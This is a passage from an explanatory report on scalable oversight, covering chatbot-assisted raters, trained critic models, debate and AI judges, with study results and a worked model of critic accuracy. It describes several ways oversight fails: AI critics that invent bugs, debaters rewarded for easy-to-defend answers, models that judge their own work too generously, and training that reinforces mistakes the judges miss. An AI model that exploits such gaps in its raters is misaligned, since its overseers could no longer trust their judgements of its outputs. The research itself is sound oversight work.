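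Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from an Anthropic chatbot and another 100 without it. One group worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions ranging from high school to professional level. The other had only five minutes per question on QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Published answer keys replaced the experts.

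| Share of questions answered correctly | Exam questions | Stories, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Using the chatbot closed a little over half the gap between unaided participants and experts on the exam questions. Participants learned to ask it for separate facts before asking the whole question. They also asked about each option in a new conversation to see whether the answers were consistent, and requested quotations they could find in the story.

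Several features of the experiment made success easier. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn when to trust the chatbot, which a rater usually can't. The unaided participants had no search engine, and having one might have given them part of the same gain. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant per task who had done better unaided than the chatbot, which left only four people in each group.

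The participants' confidence is more worrying for training. On 84 of the exam questions, the helped group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Nobody would have thought to send the other 16 or so to an expert. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to check them.

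### Written critiques

Instead of leaving raters to question a chatbot, a developer can train a model to write objections to an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, did this at OpenAI for summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. Their method had four steps:

1. Contractors wrote summaries, and the model learned from these examples.
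2. Contractors marked which of the model's own summaries had flaws and described the flaws. The model learned to do both.
3. Contractors judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict those judgements.
4. For each new summary, the model wrote eight critiques. Raters saw them with duplicates removed, in order of predicted helpfulness, and could adopt, edit or ignore them.

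Writers had deliberately hidden a flaw in some of the summaries. Raters found 27% of these flaws unaided and 45% with the critiques. The critiques did not noticeably mislead them, since the writers judged 73% of the raters' criticisms valid without help and 71% with it. In summaries written by the model, unaided raters found something to criticise in 54% and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7. With the critiques, they found something to criticise in 78% and gave an average of 4.9.

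The raters had the source text and no time limit, so they could have found every flaw themselves. The critiques made up for limited attention and patience, and the critic was trained on data from the same pool of contractors. Even with this help, raters missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model can recognise a poor answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it, in which case the rater gets no critique of the problem. The raters were also listing faults rather than choosing between two answers; the researchers had first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with.

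In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code by training critic models with RLHF. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that did not involve code. These errors were in real training data, whereas much of the evidence on missed errors comes from readers and reviewers. The count doesn't give a detection rate because the total number of errors is unknown.

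AI critics also invent bugs, which can mislead a reviewer who would otherwise have been right. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer invented ones, so they contributed mainly by rejecting the critic's false claims.

Those models are long out of date, and the 2026 studies with physicians don't show how well doctors separate true objections from false ones. The traffic-light warnings didn't specify what was wrong, and Cecil and Freedman's medical adjudicators read specific objections but had to assume these were correct.

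### Debate between models

When a single critic objects to an answer, only the rater can respond. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a second model that can respond. The two models defend different answers to the same question and take turns attacking each other's arguments. A judge who knows less than either model picks the winner, and in the full version the models are trained on the judge's decisions. Irving and colleagues hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute. For example, if one model recommended taking methotrexate every day, its opponent could quote the warning on the packet.

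Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main experiments. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues trained debaters only to be persuasive, without telling them which answers were correct, and their debates still helped both human judges and weaker models find the right answer. Kenton and colleagues used models as judges and extended the comparison to mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and debate generally did better there too.

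Michael's and Khan's experiments mostly used the QuALITY stories, which the judge could not read in full. A debater could supply the missing information by quoting a passage. In medicine, even an accurate quotation may not settle the question.

Recchia and colleagues raise the more basic concern that someone can recognise a pattern correctly without being able to say how, and that a debater in that position may do better by defending whichever answer is easier to argue for. An experienced dermatologist who recognises a rash at a glance might lose the debate to a colleague with a tidy but mistaken explanation. Training that rewards winning could then favour answers that are easy to defend over correct ones.

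Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested discussion without a human judge. Three models labeled the same texts from law, finance and biomedicine, read one another's reasons and revised their labels. Accuracy against experts' labels rose on all five datasets. But one of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its label even when the others had the right one, and the groups often failed to settle on a correct answer that one member had given at the start.

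### Did the rater find the right fault?

A rater might correctly reject the answer with the mistaken daily dose, but only because its tone is too breezy, and would approve the same dose in a more sober answer. Similarly, a debater could argue for the right answer and win with a false argument. An experiment that records only verdicts counts both as successes. To identify such cases, researchers need wrong answers in which experts have marked the location of the mistake. Recchia and colleagues built five such datasets.

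One contains 319 medical exam questions, most of which an older version of GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Two clinicians answered each question and criticised the model's long explanation. They could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, yet individual clinicians agreed with the answer key only 51% to 59% of the time. Recchia and colleagues set aside the 97 questions on which neither clinician chose the key's answer, since the disagreement could have come from clinicians' mistakes, errors in the key or differences between British and American practice.

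The clinicians could see the model's answer while they worked, which may have influenced them. Partway through, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model got only 20% of these questions right. The clinician who had answered every question then agreed with the model less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians, who had each answered a share of the questions, showed no clear change.

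Another dataset includes legal arguments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each argued for both possible answers to ten questions on contract and evidence law, and three licensed US attorneys checked every sentence. At least two of the three objected to 38% of the sentences, and exactly one objected to another 20%. In those cases, either one lawyer saw a fault that the other two missed or one objected to something sound. The lawyers' own majority decided what counted as a flaw, so these figures don't measure how often lawyers detect flaws. Ten questions is also a very small sample, though a test of lay raters and lawyers would need sentence-by-sentence marks like these.

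The science dataset is the closest to a test of expert-level errors. Specialists, most with doctorates, prepared a solution arguing for a wrong answer to each of 191 GPQA questions. They were instructed to make the first mistake subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had a search engine and a calculator.

### AI judges in place of raters

If a critic finds more mistakes than the rater it is helping, a developer may ask why the rater is needed. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt. Its choices train a reward model exactly as human choices would, or its scores serve directly as the reward, as in rubric grading. The judge costs little, its performance doesn't decline with fatigue, and it can read every pair.

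GPT-5 found 71% to 80% of the upheld errors in Cecil and Freedman's study, far above the 29% detection rate at which, in the earlier calculation, the reward starts to favour the correct methotrexate answer. But that threshold applies to each kind of mistake separately. If a judge noticed every kind 70% of the time, training would remove them all, but a judge with the same average could notice seven kinds every time and another three never. Training would then reinforce those three wherever they came with attractive text. A single model that labels all the data is more likely to miss the same kinds of mistake every time than a varied group of people, which might include someone with the relevant expertise, such as a pharmacist.

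#### Telling a wrong note from a right one

A judge can also achieve a high detection rate by objecting to everything. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested for this with pairs of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. In each pair, one note contained a mistake and the other was correct, and they typically differed by a single sentence. The models judged each note without seeing the other. A judge that guessed at random would get both notes right in about 25% of pairs.

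Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that, and the best reached 28%. The models most often flagged both notes as wrong. Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, flagged 94% of the notes that contained mistakes, but it also flagged 93% of the correct notes, so it got both right in fewer than 5% of pairs.

On the largest English set, when a model called both notes wrong, the evidence it gave for the faulty note included the faulty sentence 70% of the time on average. Such a model could be somewhat useful for directing a rater's attention, but it would make the rater just as suspicious of the correct note. Instructing the models to answer "no error" when in doubt did not fix this. On at least one dataset, seven of them went from flagging most notes to flagging few.

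All 15 were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. Zhang and Beheshti tried OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on only one set, where it got both notes right in 42% of pairs, compared with 24% for the best open model. The study therefore provides little evidence about the strongest judges of late 2026. A judge making preference comparisons also sees both answers together, so a difference in one sentence would be easier to spot.

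#### Agreement with physicians

The strongest evidence for AI judges here comes from *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). Five models answered 3,800 fill-in-the-blank flashcards for medical students, and ten physicians and nine AI judges marked the answers. On the 200 cards that every physician marked, individual physicians agreed with the majority of the other nine with an average kappa of 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten. The other judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.62.

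The physicians had the flashcard's own answer on the screen, so their task was closer to marking an exam than to finding an unsuspected mistake in a page of advice. Three of the other results matter more for training:

- Four of the five models that judged their own answers were too generous. They marked them correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. A developer who used a model to judge itself would be rewarding some of its own mistakes.
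- Physicians declined to judge more often as the questions got harder, with a median rate of 3% on the easiest and 14% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash never declined, so a developer couldn't use its silence to decide which answers need an expert.
- Combining judges hardly helped. The best panel of five models scored 0.695, practically the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone.

Older comparisons are less favourable. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had experts and AI judges choose between two answers, as in a preference comparison. The AI judges agreed with dietitians 68% of the time and with clinical psychologists 64%, where guessing would give 50%. In law, the four ordinary chat models that Tseng and colleagues tested matched experts' labels 83% to 87% of the time on a dataset of contracts, but only 43% to 47% on one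 of passages from court decisions. Newer models would probably do better on both.

#### Judgements with no answer key

For some questions, expert opinion is the only standard. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well models predict such opinions in AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first they agreed on 53% of choices, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some had disagreed about whether a technique would work, and some had misread the text. For revised judgements in which a researcher was highly confident, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68%.

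The final test has 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers would make the same choice an estimated 77% of the time. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most of the others, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored near chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

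Baig and colleagues found two causes of the models' mistakes. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. An AI judge of medical answers with the same bias might prefer the answer that addresses the patient's question most directly, even if it would be better to tell the patient that they are asking about the wrong operation.

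One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* tested neither the researchers nor the models fairly, because the researchers had around ten minutes per proposal and the models used few tokens and could not search the web. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. The test measures agreement with researchers, so it can't show whose choices would have led to better research.

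### Who checks the critic?

If AI judges can't yet replace experts, raters still have to decide which of a critic's objections to believe. A rater who can't tell whether an answer is correct may be no better at judging a critique of it. The usual reply is that checking a specific objection is easier than coming up with it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of confirming a bug in a program once someone has pointed it out.

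The methotrexate example can show how much depends on this. A critic now comments on both answers before the rater chooses. It objects to the daily dose in answer A with probability $q$, and invents a fault in the sound answer B with probability $f$. A rater who had not noticed the wrong dose accepts the true objection with probability $a$, and any rater accepts the invented one with probability $b$. The shares of raters who reject A and B are then

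$$d_A = d + (1-d)\,q\,a, \qquad d_B = f\,b$$

Raters who reject only one answer choose the other. Those who reject both or neither go by the writing and choose A with probability $s$, so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = (1-d_A)\,d_B + s\,\big[d_A d_B + (1-d_A)(1-d_B)\big]$$

As before, 20% of raters notice the daily dose unaided and $s$ is 0.7. The other figures are also invented.

| Critic | Rater | Share choosing the daily dose |
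|---|---|---|
| None | Unaided | 56% |
| Objects to 70% of wrong answers and 10% of sound ones | Accepts every objection | 23% |
| Objects to 90% of all answers, wrong or sound | Accepts every objection | 66% |
| Objects to 90% of all answers, wrong or sound | Accepts 80% of true objections and 30% of invented ones | 32% |

A selective critic helps even a rater who believes everything it writes. A critic that objects to nearly everything harms that rater's judgment, because the invented fault in B cancels the real one in A and the rater again chooses by style. But a rater who can usually tell true objections from false ones gets good results even from that critic. The reply to the objection therefore holds if $a$ is well above $b$, or if the critic is selective.

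In the experiments with summaries and code, people filtered objections reasonably well, but they had the text or program in front of them. The medical evidence is less encouraging, since some physicians who used CORA switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that came with a citation.

How easily a rater can check an objection also depends on the kind of mistake. A lay rater can confirm in a minute that methotrexate is taken once a week, even if they might never have thought to question the dose. If a critic points out that *People v. Lopez* overturned the case that a legal answer relies on, the rater knows which decision to open and what to look for. But if the critic objects that an answer should have sent the patient to hospital, there may be nothing to look up. Even physicians often disagree about emergency referrals, and a lay rater would have to make the same judgment with less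 medical knowledge.
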